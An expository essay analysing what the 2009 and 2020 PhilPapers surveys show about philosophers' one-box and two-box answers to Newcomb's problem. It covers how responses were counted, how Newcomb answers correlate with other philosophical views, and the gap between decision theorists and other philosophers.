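# What the PhilPapers surveys show about philosophers who one-box and two-box on Newcomb's problem

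## Newcomb's problem and how the surveys asked about it

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about rational choice in which two plausible ways of reasoning lead to opposite decisions. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised it. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a friend of Newcomb's in 1963, introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay, and returned to it in 1974 and 1993 (Wright, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, 2008). The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers included the problem in their 2009 and 2020 surveys of professional philosophers, which they ran through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing.

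In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday, a predictor with an excellent record predicted the agent's choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

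Nozick put the problem to friends and students. Almost all of them found the answer obvious, but they split nearly evenly on what it was, with "large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly" (quoted in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes*, 2002).

### The case for one box and the case for two

Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Let p be the probability that the predictor is right, and suppose it is the same whichever choice the agent makes. A one-boxer gets $1,000,000 if the predictor is right and nothing otherwise. A two-boxer gets $1,000 if the predictor is right and $1,001,000 otherwise. The expected values in dollars are then:

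- One box: p × 1,000,000
- Two boxes: p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000 = (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

At p = 0.99, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The two values are equal when 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, or p = 0.5005. One-boxing has the higher expected value for any p above that, so the predictor need only be slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

Many readers of Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* calculated the same cutoff and thought no puzzle remained. In a reply to their letters that Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* in 1974, Nozick pointed out that the 0.5005 cutoff holds only if each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. One correspondent, the political scientist William Riker, suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers simply value money differently. This did not satisfy Nozick, because two people can agree about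 every ordinary gamble over these sums and still choose differently in Newcomb's problem.

Causal decision theory, the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, implies that the agent should take both boxes. The predictor acted yesterday, so the agent's choice cannot change what is in the opaque box. Let q be the agent's probability that it contains the million. Since q is the same for either choice, one-boxing has an expected value of q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing has an expected value of q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better by $1,000 whatever the value of q. Decision theorists call an option dominant when it does better in every possible state of the world, as two-boxing does here.

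A two-boxer need not hope to outwit the predictor. Many of Gardner's readers objected that the predictor would foresee the dominance argument too. Nozick replied that someone who defends the argument fully expects to get only $1,000 and still thinks that taking both boxes is right.

The dispute is therefore over whether to use probabilities that treat the choice as evidence about the box or ones that track only what the choice can bring about. In the same reply, Nozick gives the example of a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One carried a gene that kills in the middle thirties and also inclines people to scholarship; the other did not. The man must decide between graduate school and professional baseball, and mildly prefers graduate school. He might pick baseball because becoming an academic would be a sign that he has the gene, but Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly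 wild". The choice is evidence about who his father is but has no influence on it.

Nozick concluded that a merely evidential link between acts and states is not enough to overturn dominance. He also saw that the example does not settle Newcomb's problem by itself. He held that anyone who relies on such a parallel must explain why the Newcomb case looks so much less clear, without giving a reason to decide the two cases differently. He required the same of one-boxers who compared the situation to one in which the agent simply moves first.

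One-boxers reply that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Philosophers call this the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection of the same name, Spencer describes the two-boxers' answer. They say the comparison is unfair because most one-boxers faced a full box and most two-boxers an empty one. Among agents who faced the same contents, two-boxers are always $1,000 richer.

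Arif Ahmed, who edited the collection, accepts that a fair comparison must hold opportunities equal, but he counts an outcome as an opportunity if the agent's confidence in it depends on what the agent currently intends to do. On that definition, everyone who faces a reliable but imperfect predictor has the same opportunities, and one-boxers are again richer on average. Spencer is unconvinced, because this definition implies that one could improve people's opportunities just by deluding them.

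### Who took part and what they read

Bourget and Chalmers (2013), in *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, report that the 2009 survey targeted the 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 philosophy departments. They took 89 departments from the Philosophical Gourmet Report, a ranking of graduate programmes in the English-speaking world, and chose the other ten for comparable strength in analytic philosophy. Of the 99 departments, 62 were in the United States and 18 in the United Kingdom. All the target faculty were invited, and 931 (47.2%) completed the survey. It was also open to anyone else, and more than two thousand others took it, but the published analysis focuses on the target group.

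Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge that this population leans strongly towards analytic philosophy, so the results are a poor guide to the views of philosophers from other traditions. In the target group, men responded more often than women (48% compared with 37.7%). Correcting for gender and region changed every main answer by less than one percentage point.

The second survey ran in October and November 2020. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers explain that they enlarged the target population and raised the number of questions from 30 to 100. The new target group had 7,685 members: 6,112 faculty in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and 1,573 philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Newcomb's problem was among the 40 questions that every respondent saw.

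In both years the whole question was "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" It did not describe the boxes or give the payoffs or the predictor's accuracy. By contrast, the trolley question listed in PhilPapers' *Survey questions* includes a summary of the case (five people straight ahead, one on the side track) and asks what one ought to do.

Bourget and Chalmers defend short labels by arguing that fuller statements would have required many arbitrary choices and introduced new ambiguities. That is a fair defence, but it meant that respondents had to know the problem already, and each answered whichever version they remembered. The predictor's accuracy can determine which choice the evidential calculation favours, and the data do not show what accuracy respondents had in mind.

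Respondents could "accept" or "lean toward" either option. In 2009 they could instead accept both, reject both, accept an intermediate view or another alternative, say that the question was too unclear or that there was no fact of the matter, say that they were undecided or not familiar enough with the issue, choose "other", or skip the question. In 2020 they could also judge each option separately and write in their own view.

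Neither survey included a question about decision theory itself. In a planning document for the second survey, PhilPapers (2020) lists "Decision theory: causal or evidential?" among the questions that the surveyors considered and left out. The answers would have been useful, because we can't safely infer which decision theory philosophers hold from how many boxes they take. Philosophers standardly pair causal decision theory with two boxes and evidential decision theory with one, as Spencer notes, but some contributors to the collection he reviews complicate the pairing. Huw Price and Yang Liu argue that on a subjectivist view of causation the one-boxer causes the million to be there, so causal decision theory also recommends one box. Preston Greene explores ranking dispositions to choose by how well they pay, which favours one box even when both boxes are transparent. Some one-boxers in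 the surveys could hold views like these, and their answers would look the same as an evidential decision theorist's.

### The results, and what to divide by

PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results* lists 931 respondents for 2009, of whom 292 accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 198 accepted or leaned toward one, and 441 gave some "other" answer. About two-thirds of the two-boxers chose "accept" over "lean toward", compared with a little over half of the one-boxers.

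"Other" was the most common response, at 47.4%, but most of the respondents in this category took no position on the problem. According to Bourget and Chalmers's detailed figures, 23.5% of all respondents said they were insufficiently familiar with the issue, 13.3% were undecided, 4.7% skipped the question and 2.0% found it too unclear. That leaves roughly 4% for all other responses, including the view that both answers are wrong.

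For 2020, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* excludes the 714 respondents who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough, the most excluded for any main question. Of the remaining 1,071, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one. With the 714 included, the figures are 23.4% and 18.7%.

A third method drops every "other" answer, so that the two main options sum to 100%. The resulting normalised share is the figure to use for comparing the sizes of the two camps, but it doesn't show how many philosophers belong to neither. The table compares the three methods. The 2009 figures in its second row and the 2020 normalised shares were calculated from the published results.

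| Survey and denominator | Two boxes | One box | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, all respondents (931) | 31.4% | 21.3% | 47.4% |
| 2009, without skipped and unfamiliar | about 44% | about 30% | about 27% |
| 2009, normalised share | 59.6% | 40.4% | – |
| 2020, all respondents (1,785) | 23.4% | 18.7% | 58.1% |
| 2020, without skipped and unfamiliar (1,071) | 39.0% | 31.2% | 30.2% |
| 2020, normalised share | 55.6% | 44.4% | – |

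(Some rows add up to slightly more than 100%, because of rounding and because a few respondents in 2020 endorsed both options.)

Two-boxing leads on every method, though never with a majority of all respondents. Nozick's "almost evenly" was not far off for people who take a side. To check whether the 2020 results depended on who chose to respond, the surveyors reweighted the answers by gender and specialisation to match the target population. The balance barely changed, with two boxes falling from 23.4% to 21.2% and one box from 18.7% to 17.4%.

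### Did opinion change between 2009 and 2020?

The headline figures from the 2009 and 2020 surveys do not reliably show how opinion changed. Two-boxing rose from 31.4% to 39.0% and one-boxing from 21.3% to 31.2%, but the 2009 percentages include people who skipped the question or did not know the issue, while the 2020 percentages exclude them. When all respondents are counted in both years, both options appear to have lost ground. That comparison is also unreliable, because the 2020 survey covered a far broader population and made it easier to endorse several answers. PhilPapers warns against comparing the main 2020 results with those from 2009 for reasons of this kind.

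To measure change, the surveyors returned to the 2009 method, counting skipped and unfamiliar answers as "other" and leaving endorsements of both options out of the two main totals. Two of the comparisons made this way are especially useful here. The first is between the 99 departments from 2009 and 100 "comparable departments" from 2020, chosen largely by the same kind of ranking. In the 2020 departments, 648 of the 2,407 philosophers completed the survey. The second compares the 2009 and 2020 answers of people in the 2009 target group who responded both times.

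| Comparison | Two boxes, 2009 | Two boxes, 2020 | One box, 2009 | One box, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable departments | 31.4% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 20.1% |
| Same people | 35.0% | 33.5% | 23.1% | 21.7% |

The split between one-boxers and two-boxers barely changed between the surveys. The largest change at comparable departments is 1.2 percentage points, and treating the two groups of respondents as random samples gives a standard error of about two points for that difference. Among people who answered both surveys, one-boxing and two-boxing each fell by about 1.5 points while "other" answers rose, so the gap between the two stayed about the same. However, these totals would be the same if some philosophers had switched to one-boxing and an equal number had switched to two-boxing.

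The normalised share for two-boxing fell to 55.6% in the full 2020 results, but at departments comparable to those surveyed in 2009 it was about 61%, close to the 2009 figure. The drop therefore seems to come from the wider population surveyed in 2020 rather than from a change of mind at such departments.

### What philosophers expected

Alongside the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers ran a "metasurvey" in which philosophers predicted how the target group would answer. For each question, participants gave a percentage for each main option and a single percentage for all "other" responses combined. The 216 participants who belonged to the target group greatly underestimated the share of "other" answers across the survey, so Bourget and Chalmers compared normalised shares.

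The average guess was that 60.0% would choose two boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the actual share was 59.6%. Few average guesses were this accurate. On scientific realism, for example, the average guess was almost 20 points too low.

Individual philosophers' guesses were much less accurate than the average of their guesses. According to Bourget and Chalmers, a typical guess on Newcomb's problem missed by 15.7 points, slightly more than the 14.8-point average for the whole metasurvey. Errors in opposite directions cancelled out. For example, guesses of 75% and 45% are each about 15 points off, but they average 60%. An error of that size can make a moderate lead for two-boxing look like a three-to-one majority or a narrow lead for one-boxing. The surveyors dropped the metasurvey in 2020 because they thought the 2009 results were by then too well known for guesses to be interesting.

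## How Newcomb answers go with other philosophical views

Respondents' answers to Newcomb's problem are only weakly linked to their answers to the surveys' dozens of other questions. In 2009 the strongest correlation between a Newcomb answer and another philosophical view was 0.141, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Bourget and Chalmers list the 50 most strongly correlated pairs of views in that survey, down to 0.24, and none includes a Newcomb answer. Their 2020 list stops at 0.35 and doesn't include one either.

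### How answers become coefficients

For the 2009 data, Bourget and Chalmers scored each respondent on each view: +2 for accepting it, +1 for leaning toward it, −1 for leaning toward a rival view and −2 for accepting a rival. Someone who leans toward one box therefore scores +1 for one-boxing and −1 for two-boxing. Because the two scores are always opposites, a correlation of 0.12 with two-boxing is equivalent to one of −0.12 with one-boxing.

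The correlation coefficient, r, compares two columns of scores. For each respondent, subtract the column average from each score and multiply the two differences. The product is positive if the person is above average on both views or below average on both, and negative if the person is above on one and below on the other. Then add up the products and divide by a term that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

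r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are a respondent's two scores, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Suppose four philosophers score 2, 1, −1 and −2 for one-boxing and 1, −1, 2 and −2 for theism. Both averages are 0. The products of each philosopher's two scores are 2, −1, −2 and 4, which add up to 3, and the squares of each set of scores add up to 10. So r = 3/√(10 × 10) = 0.3.

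The two published accounts of how "other" answers were scored in 2009 differ. According to the paper, skipped questions do not count, "accept another alternative" scores −2 for each listed view, accepting both options scores 2, rejecting both scores −2, and most remaining answers score 0. According to PhilPapers' *Correlations*, an explanatory page on the survey site, respondents who said they were insufficiently familiar with the issue are also left out, and all remaining "other" answers score 0.

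This matters for Newcomb's problem because nearly a quarter of the respondents were unfamiliar with it. The published figures seem to follow the site's rule. The coefficient for Newcomb's problem and belief in God is based on 655 pairs of answers, and about 668 respondents answered the Newcomb question without saying they were unfamiliar with it. Counting the unfamiliar as zeros would have produced well over 800 pairs. Undecided respondents do count, as midpoints between one-boxing and two-boxing.

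The 2020 figures are calculated differently. For each pair of views, PhilPapers shows a table of four counts, and the stated number of pairs is their sum, so it includes only people who took a side on both questions. In one table for the question about causation, the counts are 139, 163, 102 and 342, which add up to the stated total of 746. These counts alone would give a coefficient of 0.24, but the published one is 0.27, presumably because "accept" still counts for more than "lean toward". Coefficients from the two years are therefore not strictly comparable.

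### How to read a small coefficient

Bourget and Chalmers illustrate a coefficient of about 0.2 with two views unrelated to Newcomb's problem, non-cognitivism and naturalism, which correlate at 0.204. Cognitivists hold that moral judgements express beliefs, while non-cognitivists hold that they express attitudes instead. Naturalism is roughly the view that philosophy should stay within the scientific picture of the world. Among non-cognitivists, 70.2% are naturalists, compared with 51.7% of cognitivists.

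A gap of 18.5 percentage points is a poor basis for guessing any one person's views, since most philosophers in both groups are naturalists. The square of the correlation r is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a linear relation with the other accounts for. This share is about 4% for r = 0.204 and 2% for the strongest Newcomb correlation, r = 0.141.

If two questions each split respondents evenly and everyone took a side with equal conviction, the correlation coefficient r would equal the gap between the two sides of the first question in how often they gave a particular answer to the second. An r of 0.14 would then mean that 57% of one side and 43% of the other gave that answer.

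Bourget and Chalmers note that researchers often regard correlations of 0.1 and 0.2 as too weak to support conclusions about mechanisms. They present their own correlations as sociological facts and propose no mechanism.

### The links found in 2009

PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* lists correlations from the 2009 survey with coefficients of 0.1 or more. Seven of them link a Newcomb answer to another philosophical view. The table shows each as a correlation with one-boxing.

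| View that goes with one-boxing | What it holds | r |
|---|---|---|
| A-theory of time | The difference between past, present and future is an objective feature of the world | 0.141 |
| Non-physicalism | The mind is not wholly physical | 0.139 |
| Non-classical logic | Some principle of standard logic fails, such as that every statement is true or false | 0.136 |
| Communitarianism | Politics should give special weight to community and shared traditions | 0.128 |
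| Theism | God exists | 0.125 |
| Scientific anti-realism | Successful science need not give a true account of unobservable things | 0.121 |
| Motivational internalism | Anyone who sincerely judges an act right is thereby motivated to do it | 0.102 |

Two-boxing correlates with the opposite views, including physicalism, atheism and scientific realism. In 2009, one-boxing was less popular than two-boxing, and every view in the table except motivational internalism was also less popular than its main rival.

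These seven correlations are not independent, because several of the views go together. Atheism correlates with physicalism at 0.393, and the A-theory with non-physicalism at 0.23. Philosophers who believe in God are more likely than others to reject physicalism, so the same people may account for the links that theism and non-physicalism each have with one-boxing. Pairwise coefficients cannot show whether theists would still one-box more often than atheists who share their view of the mind.

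Free will and naturalism are missing from the table because the PhilPapers list does not pair either with a Newcomb answer. The free will question offered compatibilism (free will can exist even if earlier events determine every choice), libertarianism (people have free will, and it could not exist under such determinism) and the view that there is no free will. The list leaves out some redundant pairs, but pairing these views with Newcomb answers would not obviously be redundant, so the coefficients were probably below 0.1. A link that weak accounts for less than 1% of the variation in Newcomb answers. The three theories in the ethics question (consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics) are also missing, probably for the same reason.

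The survey also asked which dead philosophers respondents identified with. The strongest Newcomb correlation in the 2009 list was between one-boxing and identifying with Ludwig Wittgenstein (0.15). Identifying with David Lewis, who defended two-boxing, correlated with taking both boxes (0.119).

### Do most theists take one box?

*Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a post on the online rationality forum LessWrong, reports a correlation between theism and one-boxing, with a p-value of 0.001. This means that a correlation at least this strong would turn up about once in a thousand samples if the two answers were unrelated. The post also says that most theists with an opinion on the problem are one-boxers.

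A rough calculation from the coefficient gives a similar result. In 2009, 59.6% of respondents who took a side on Newcomb's problem were two-boxers, and 16.7% of those who took a side on God were theists. If we treat every respondent as simply for or against each view, a coefficient of 0.125 implies that about 46% of theists and 62% of atheists take two boxes.

The difference between theists and atheists is better established than the claim about most theists. Only about 136 respondents were theists. If they took sides on Newcomb's problem as often as everyone else, about 70 of them had an opinion, and a 54% to 46% split among 70 people could easily be due to chance.

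### What the 2020 survey adds

The 2020 survey included questions that seem closer to the dispute over Newcomb's problem. One was about the nature of causation, and its options were that causes make a difference to their effects, that they produce them through some process, that causation is primitive (nothing more basic explains it), and that it does not exist. Since the dispute is about whether to care about what an act causes or what it indicates, one might expect answers to the two questions to correlate.

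Philosophers' views of causation are at most modestly correlated with their answers to Newcomb's problem. The strongest correlation that PhilPapers reports between a view of causation and an answer to any other main question is 0.27, so the correlation with a Newcomb answer can't be higher than that and could be close to zero.

The 2020 survey also asked for the first time about practical reason and the Sleeping Beauty problem. Humeans about practical reason hold that a person's reasons for acting depend on what that person desires. Sleeping Beauty is a puzzle about how confident someone should be that a coin landed heads when the toss decides whether she wakes once or twice. The published list of the strongest pairs shows only that any link between either question and Newcomb's problem is weaker than 0.35. The same limit applies to free will, theism, physicalism and naturalism in 2020. None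 of these links can be strong, but they could still be larger than any found in 2009.

### The seventh component

Two-boxing figures prominently in one part of the 2009 analysis. Bourget and Chalmers used principal component analysis, which finds weighted combinations of answers that capture as much as possible of the variation among respondents. They included one answer from each of 30 questions and extracted seven components. They then rotated the components, which keeps them uncorrelated and tends to tie each to a small number of answers. An answer's loading on a component is its correlation with that component.

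Two-boxing has the highest loading on the seventh component, at 0.58, followed by classical logic and invariantism about knowledge claims, at 0.48 each. Invariantism is the view that the standard for counting as knowing something does not change with the speaker's context. No other answer reaches 0.35, the lowest loading that Bourget and Chalmers display.

Newcomb answers have a loading of 0.58 on the component, much higher than the pairwise coefficients, but they are bound to correlate with it because it is built partly from them. The direct correlations between the views are small. Two-boxing correlates with classical logic at 0.136, and classical logic correlates with invariantism at 0.166. Two-boxing and invariantism are not in the list of pairs that correlate at 0.1 or above. The component is a loose grouping of views, and it does not show that two-boxers are typically invariantists.

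Bourget and Chalmers could not say what the component captures. It correlates weakly with a later year of birth (0.11), with identifying with Lewis (0.14) and, negatively, with identifying with Aristotle (−0.12). They list no correlation with any area of specialisation. They suggest that it might reflect the views of particular philosophers, though identifying with Lewis would account for only about 2% of its variance.

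The grouping also depends on the method. The surveyors repeated the analysis with other rotations and with five versions of factor analysis, a related technique. The first five components stayed essentially the same, but the sixth and seventh changed somewhat. The seventh is therefore among the least stable components, and it is also the hardest to interpret.

### Groups in which one-boxers drew level

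The 2020 survey site breaks down Newcomb answers by the views that correlate most strongly with them. Among all respondents who took a side, 334 (44.4%) chose one box and 418 chose two. Seventeen of the groups on the site had at least as many one-boxers as two-boxers. The table lists these groups by the size of the one-boxers' lead, with percentages calculated from the counts.

| Respondents who favoured | One box | Two boxes | One-boxers' share |
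|---|---|---|---|
| Communitarianism | 84 | 67 | 55.6% |
| Radical contextualism (the content of most or all expressions depends on context) | 49 | 34 | 59.0% |
| Knowledge as justified true belief | 49 | 34 | 59.0% |
| A pragmatic response to scepticism about the external world | 51 | 37 | 58.0% |
| Virtue ethics (ethics centres on good character) | 112 | 100 | 52.8% |
| Quine, as a philosopher they identify with | 33 | 22 | 60.0% |
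| The moral argument as the strongest for theism | 22 | 12 | 64.7% |
| Reading Hume as a sceptic | 72 | 63 | 53.3% |
| Wisdom as the aim of philosophy | 96 | 88 | 52.2% |
| The view that there is no philosophical knowledge | 12 | 5 | 70.6% |
| Marx, as a philosopher they identify with | 8 | 2 | 80.0% |
| Goodness or justice as the aim of philosophy | 73 | 69 | 51.4% |
| The view that there is no a priori knowledge (knowledge independent of experience) | 62 | 58 | 51.7% |
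| Panpsychism (consciousness is present throughout nature) | 16 | 13 | 55.2% |
| Scepticism about the external world | 20 | 18 | 52.6% |
| Eating both meat and other animal products as permissible | 168 | 168 | 50.0% |
| An epistemic theory of truth (truth depends on what can be known or justified) | 26 | 26 | 50.0% |

The list exaggerates the differences, so it is not a reliable description of the typical one-boxer. A group's share of one-boxers depends partly on its members' real leanings and partly on chance in who answered. Selecting the groups with the highest shares therefore tends to select groups where chance raised the share. In a repeat survey, most of these shares would probably fall back towards 44.4%.

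Small groups can differ widely from the overall share by chance. If the ten respondents who identified with Marx had been no different from everyone else, there would still have been about a 2.5% chance of eight or more one-boxers among them. Among a hundred such groups, we would expect two or three to reach that level by luck. The even split among the 336 people who think it permissible to eat meat is stronger evidence of a difference, because a group that large is much less likely to differ much from the overall share by chance.

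Bourget and Chalmers warn in the 2009 paper that some correlations could arise by chance. They had 2,023 pairs of answers that could have correlated, so even if no views were related, about 20 pairs would reach the 0.01 significance level and two would reach the 0.001 level. The 2020 survey had 100 questions, and so many more pairs that could correlate by chance.

Chance is unlikely to explain all seven of the 2009 links, however. The other 29 questions had 48 answers that could be paired with Newcomb's problem, counting each two-option question once. Among 48 comparisons, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.5 links significant at the 0.01 level. With roughly 650 respondents per pair, that level corresponds to a correlation coefficient of about 0.10, which all seven exceed. This test is rough because the other views are also linked to one another, but chance would usually produce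 far fewer than seven links.

The 17 groups overlap too, since respondents could endorse several answers to one question. According to PhilPapers, 31.2% of those who answered the question about philosophy's aim chose wisdom, but only 10.1% chose it alone. Communitarianism and virtue ethics, both in the table, correlated at 0.207 in 2009.

Links that appear in both surveys deserve more confidence, and the clearest is between communitarianism and one-boxing. Among the 2020 respondents who took a side, 55.6% of communitarians were one-boxers, compared with about 42% of the others. These counts imply a coefficient of about 0.11, close to the 0.128 found in 2009. Some philosophers answered both surveys, so the second result is not a fully independent check.

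The same calculation gives virtue ethics a coefficient of about 0.11, but the coefficient did not reach 0.1 in 2009. Theists, non-physicalists and A-theorists are not among the 17 groups. Either two-boxers outnumbered one-boxers among them in 2020, or their links with Newcomb's problem were too weak for the site to display.

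## How decision theorists differ from other philosophers

Decision theorists take two boxes more often than other philosophers do. In the 2020 survey the gap was 23.4 percentage points, which the surveyors rank among the largest differences between specialists and non-specialists on any question. But only about 44 decision theorists took a side that year, and 27 in 2009, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The cause of the gap is even harder to establish, and it affects whether the specialists' majority can be treated as evidence for two-boxing.

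### The gap in each survey

Specialists here are respondents who listed decision theory as an area of specialisation. The surveyors compared them with everyone else by normalised share, because specialists rarely say that they don't know the issue. In 2009, 4 of the 31 decision theorists (about 13%) gave an "other" answer to the Newcomb question, compared with 47.4% of all respondents.

Bourget and Chalmers report that 70.4% of the decision theorists who took a side in 2009 chose two boxes, compared with 59.1% of other philosophers. Of these 27 decision theorists, 19 chose two boxes (13 accepted that answer and 6 leaned toward it) and 8 chose one box (7 accepted and 1 leaned). If they had chosen two boxes at the same rate as other philosophers, about 16 would have done so, three fewer than the actual number.

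In 2020, 22.7% of the decision theorists who took a side chose one box, compared with 46.1% of other philosophers. Of the 48 decision theorists who knew the problem well enough to answer, 21% endorsed one box and 73% endorsed two, or 10 and 35 people. The 22.7% figure matches 10 out of 44, so one person probably endorsed both options and four endorsed neither.

The table shows two-boxing shares, with a 95% interval for the decision theorists. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true share in about 95 of 100 random samples. The 2020 share is 100% minus the one-boxing share. The last row uses counts inferred from rounded percentages.

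| Survey | Decision theorists who took a side | Their two-boxing share | 95% interval | Other philosophers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 27 | 70.4% | 52% to 84% | 59.1% | 11.3 |
| 2020, all departments | 44 | 77.3% | 63% to 87% | 53.9% | 23.4 |
| 2020, comparable departments | 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% | about 59% | about 16 |

The 2009 result is weak evidence by itself. Even if decision theorists were no different from their colleagues, a gap of 11 points or more in either direction would occur by chance in about a quarter of surveys this size. A gap as large as the one in 2020 would occur by chance in only about one in 400. A real difference is therefore likely, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 36 points. These calculations treat the respondents as a random sample of decision theorists, but they were not, because people chose whether to reply.

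The correlation between specialising in decision theory and one-boxing in 2020 was only −0.13, which may look too small for a gap of 23 points. The coefficient is low because decision theorists are so rare. They made up about 6% of the people who took a side, and so few people can't account for much of the variation among all respondents. If half the respondents had been decision theorists, the same gap would have produced a correlation of about −0.25. (The coefficient covers 964 people, more than took a side, because the surveyors scored undecided respondents as neutral.)

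### Did the gap widen?

The gap roughly doubled between the surveys, from 11.3 to 23.4 points. About 7 points of the increase came from a rise in two-boxing among decision theorists, and about 5 from a fall among other philosophers, from 59.1% to 53.9%.

The fall in two-boxing among other philosophers, like the overall fall, disappears when only the comparable departments are counted. About 59% of non-specialists there chose two boxes in 2020, and the gap between them and decision theorists was about 16 points. Most of the decision theorists at those departments are presumably also in the full 2020 figures, so this comparison is mainly a check on the non-specialist result and adds little independent evidence about specialists.

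Decision theorists may not have changed either. One survey included 27 of them and the other 44, so chance alone could easily produce a 7-point rise in their share. It could also produce the whole 12-point increase in the gap more than a quarter of the time. Both surveys found a difference in the same direction, but they can't show that it grew.

### Other fields

At the comparable departments in 2020, decision theorists favoured two boxes by a wider margin than any other specialism. The next widest margin was among philosophers of gender, race and sexuality, with seven two-boxers and three one-boxers. Only two specialisms favoured one box: ancient Greek and Roman philosophy, by seven people to five, and aesthetics, by four to three. These numbers are so small that the ranking of fields would look quite different if a handful of people had answered otherwise.

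The larger fields are more informative, and in most of them the share of two-boxers was close to the overall figure of about 61%. Among those who took a side, roughly 59% of epistemologists, 58% of metaphysicians, 57% of normative ethicists and 62% of logicians chose two boxes. The share was slightly higher among philosophers of language and of mind, at about 65%.

Logicians split much like everyone else on Newcomb's problem, which counts against the idea that the gap exists because comfort with formal methods leads people to two-box. In 2020, specialising in logic correlated more strongly with valuing formal philosophy (0.20) than specialising in decision theory did (0.14).

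### Training, selection or a shared cause

Studying decision theory might persuade people to take both boxes. Working through cases like Nozick's example of the fatal gene, for instance, may lead students to distrust evidential reasoning in general. Alternatively, people who already find causal reasoning natural might enjoy the subject more and stay in it. Some other trait might also incline people both to study decision theory and to take both boxes.

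Decision theorists also differ from other philosophers on questions besides Newcomb's problem. In 2020, specialising in decision theory correlated with holding a Humean view of practical reason (0.21), favouring capitalism over socialism (0.15) and thinking that a person would survive having their brain replaced by a digital emulation (0.15). All three correlations are slightly stronger than the one with Newcomb's problem. According to *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, the decision theorists in the 2009 survey were also more likely than faculty in general to be atheists, physicalists and compatibilists about free will.

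The published coefficients allow a rough test of whether one of these traits could explain the gap. Suppose that a trait T is the only reason why decision theorists one-box less, and that all the relations are linear. Then:

r(specialism, one-boxing) = r(specialism, T) × r(T, one-boxing)

If T is a Humean view of practical reason, the equation becomes −0.13 = 0.21 × r(T, one-boxing), so Humeanism would have to correlate with one-boxing at about −0.62. The actual correlation is weaker than 0.35 in either direction, so Humeanism could account for at most about 0.07 of the 0.13, and probably accounts for much less. Views on capitalism and on uploading also correlate with one-boxing at less than 0.35 in either direction, and could each account for at most about 0.05.

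Atheism alone does not seem to explain the 2009 gap either. An estimated 62% of atheists took two boxes, so even a field made up entirely of atheists would be expected to fall short of the decision theorists' 70.4%. No single view among those tested looks strong enough to explain the gap, but a shared cause is still possible, because several traits could act together and a survey answer is a crude measure of a person's outlook.

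That leaves training and selection, which the surveys can't separate. The LessWrong post points out that faculty have both learned more and passed through more selection than philosophy undergraduates, so comparing them with the undergraduates, who split almost evenly, doesn't help. Among people who answered both surveys, the overall split hardly changed in eleven years. This is weak evidence that if study changes philosophers' minds, it does so mainly before they reach permanent posts, because switches in opposite directions would cancel out and few of those people were decision theorists.

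The surveyors say they cannot tell from their data whether philosophers' views influence their choice of field, their field influences their views, or both. To find out, someone would have to ask the same students about Newcomb's problem before and after they studied decision theory, and see which of them stayed in the field.

### Is the specialists' majority evidence for two-boxing?

Bourget and Chalmers describe a general argument for deferring to philosophers in their paper on the 2009 survey. Philosophers have spent years thinking about these questions, so one might regard them as experts, and people treat agreement among experts on evolution or climate change as strong evidence. Bourget and Chalmers don't endorse the argument, since philosophy arguably converges less over time than science does. They conclude only that specialist opinion exists in philosophy, "whether or not specialists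 are more likely to be right".

The argument has some force for Newcomb's problem. Decision theorists know the standard arguments on both sides, including the objection that one-boxers end up richer. They are less likely than other respondents to have misremembered the case or to take two boxes in the hope of outwitting the predictor. If they favour two boxes by more than three to one, a non-specialist who leans towards one box has a reason to wonder what considerations led them to that view.

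How good a reason depends on whether the specialists reached their views independently. Suppose that each has a 55% chance of being right, barely better than a coin toss, and that one answer is correct. With 34 specialists for two boxes and 10 for one, the evidence would favour two-boxing by a factor of

(0.55 / 0.45)^(34 − 10) ≈ 120

Someone who started out undecided should then be more than 99% confident in two-boxing. Almost all of that confidence comes from assuming that decision theorists' opinions are independent, which is implausible because they read the same papers and often learned from the same teachers. If their opinions were equivalent to only five independent ones, split four to one, the factor would be (0.55 / 0.45)^3, or about 1.8. And if the majority came entirely from selection, because people with causal intuitions entered the field and never changed their minds, the split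 would be just as likely whichever answer was correct. The factor would then be 1, and the majority would add no evidence beyond their initial intuitions.

Philosophy of religion shows why selection into a specialty is a serious worry. In 2020, 77.8% of its specialists who took a side were theists, compared with 17.0% of other philosophers. The 2009 figures were about 79% and 13%. Few atheist philosophers treat this as strong evidence for God, and the obvious explanation is that believers are more likely to take up the subject. Anyone who dismisses the theist majority but defers to decision theorists on Newcomb's problem needs to explain why the two cases differ.

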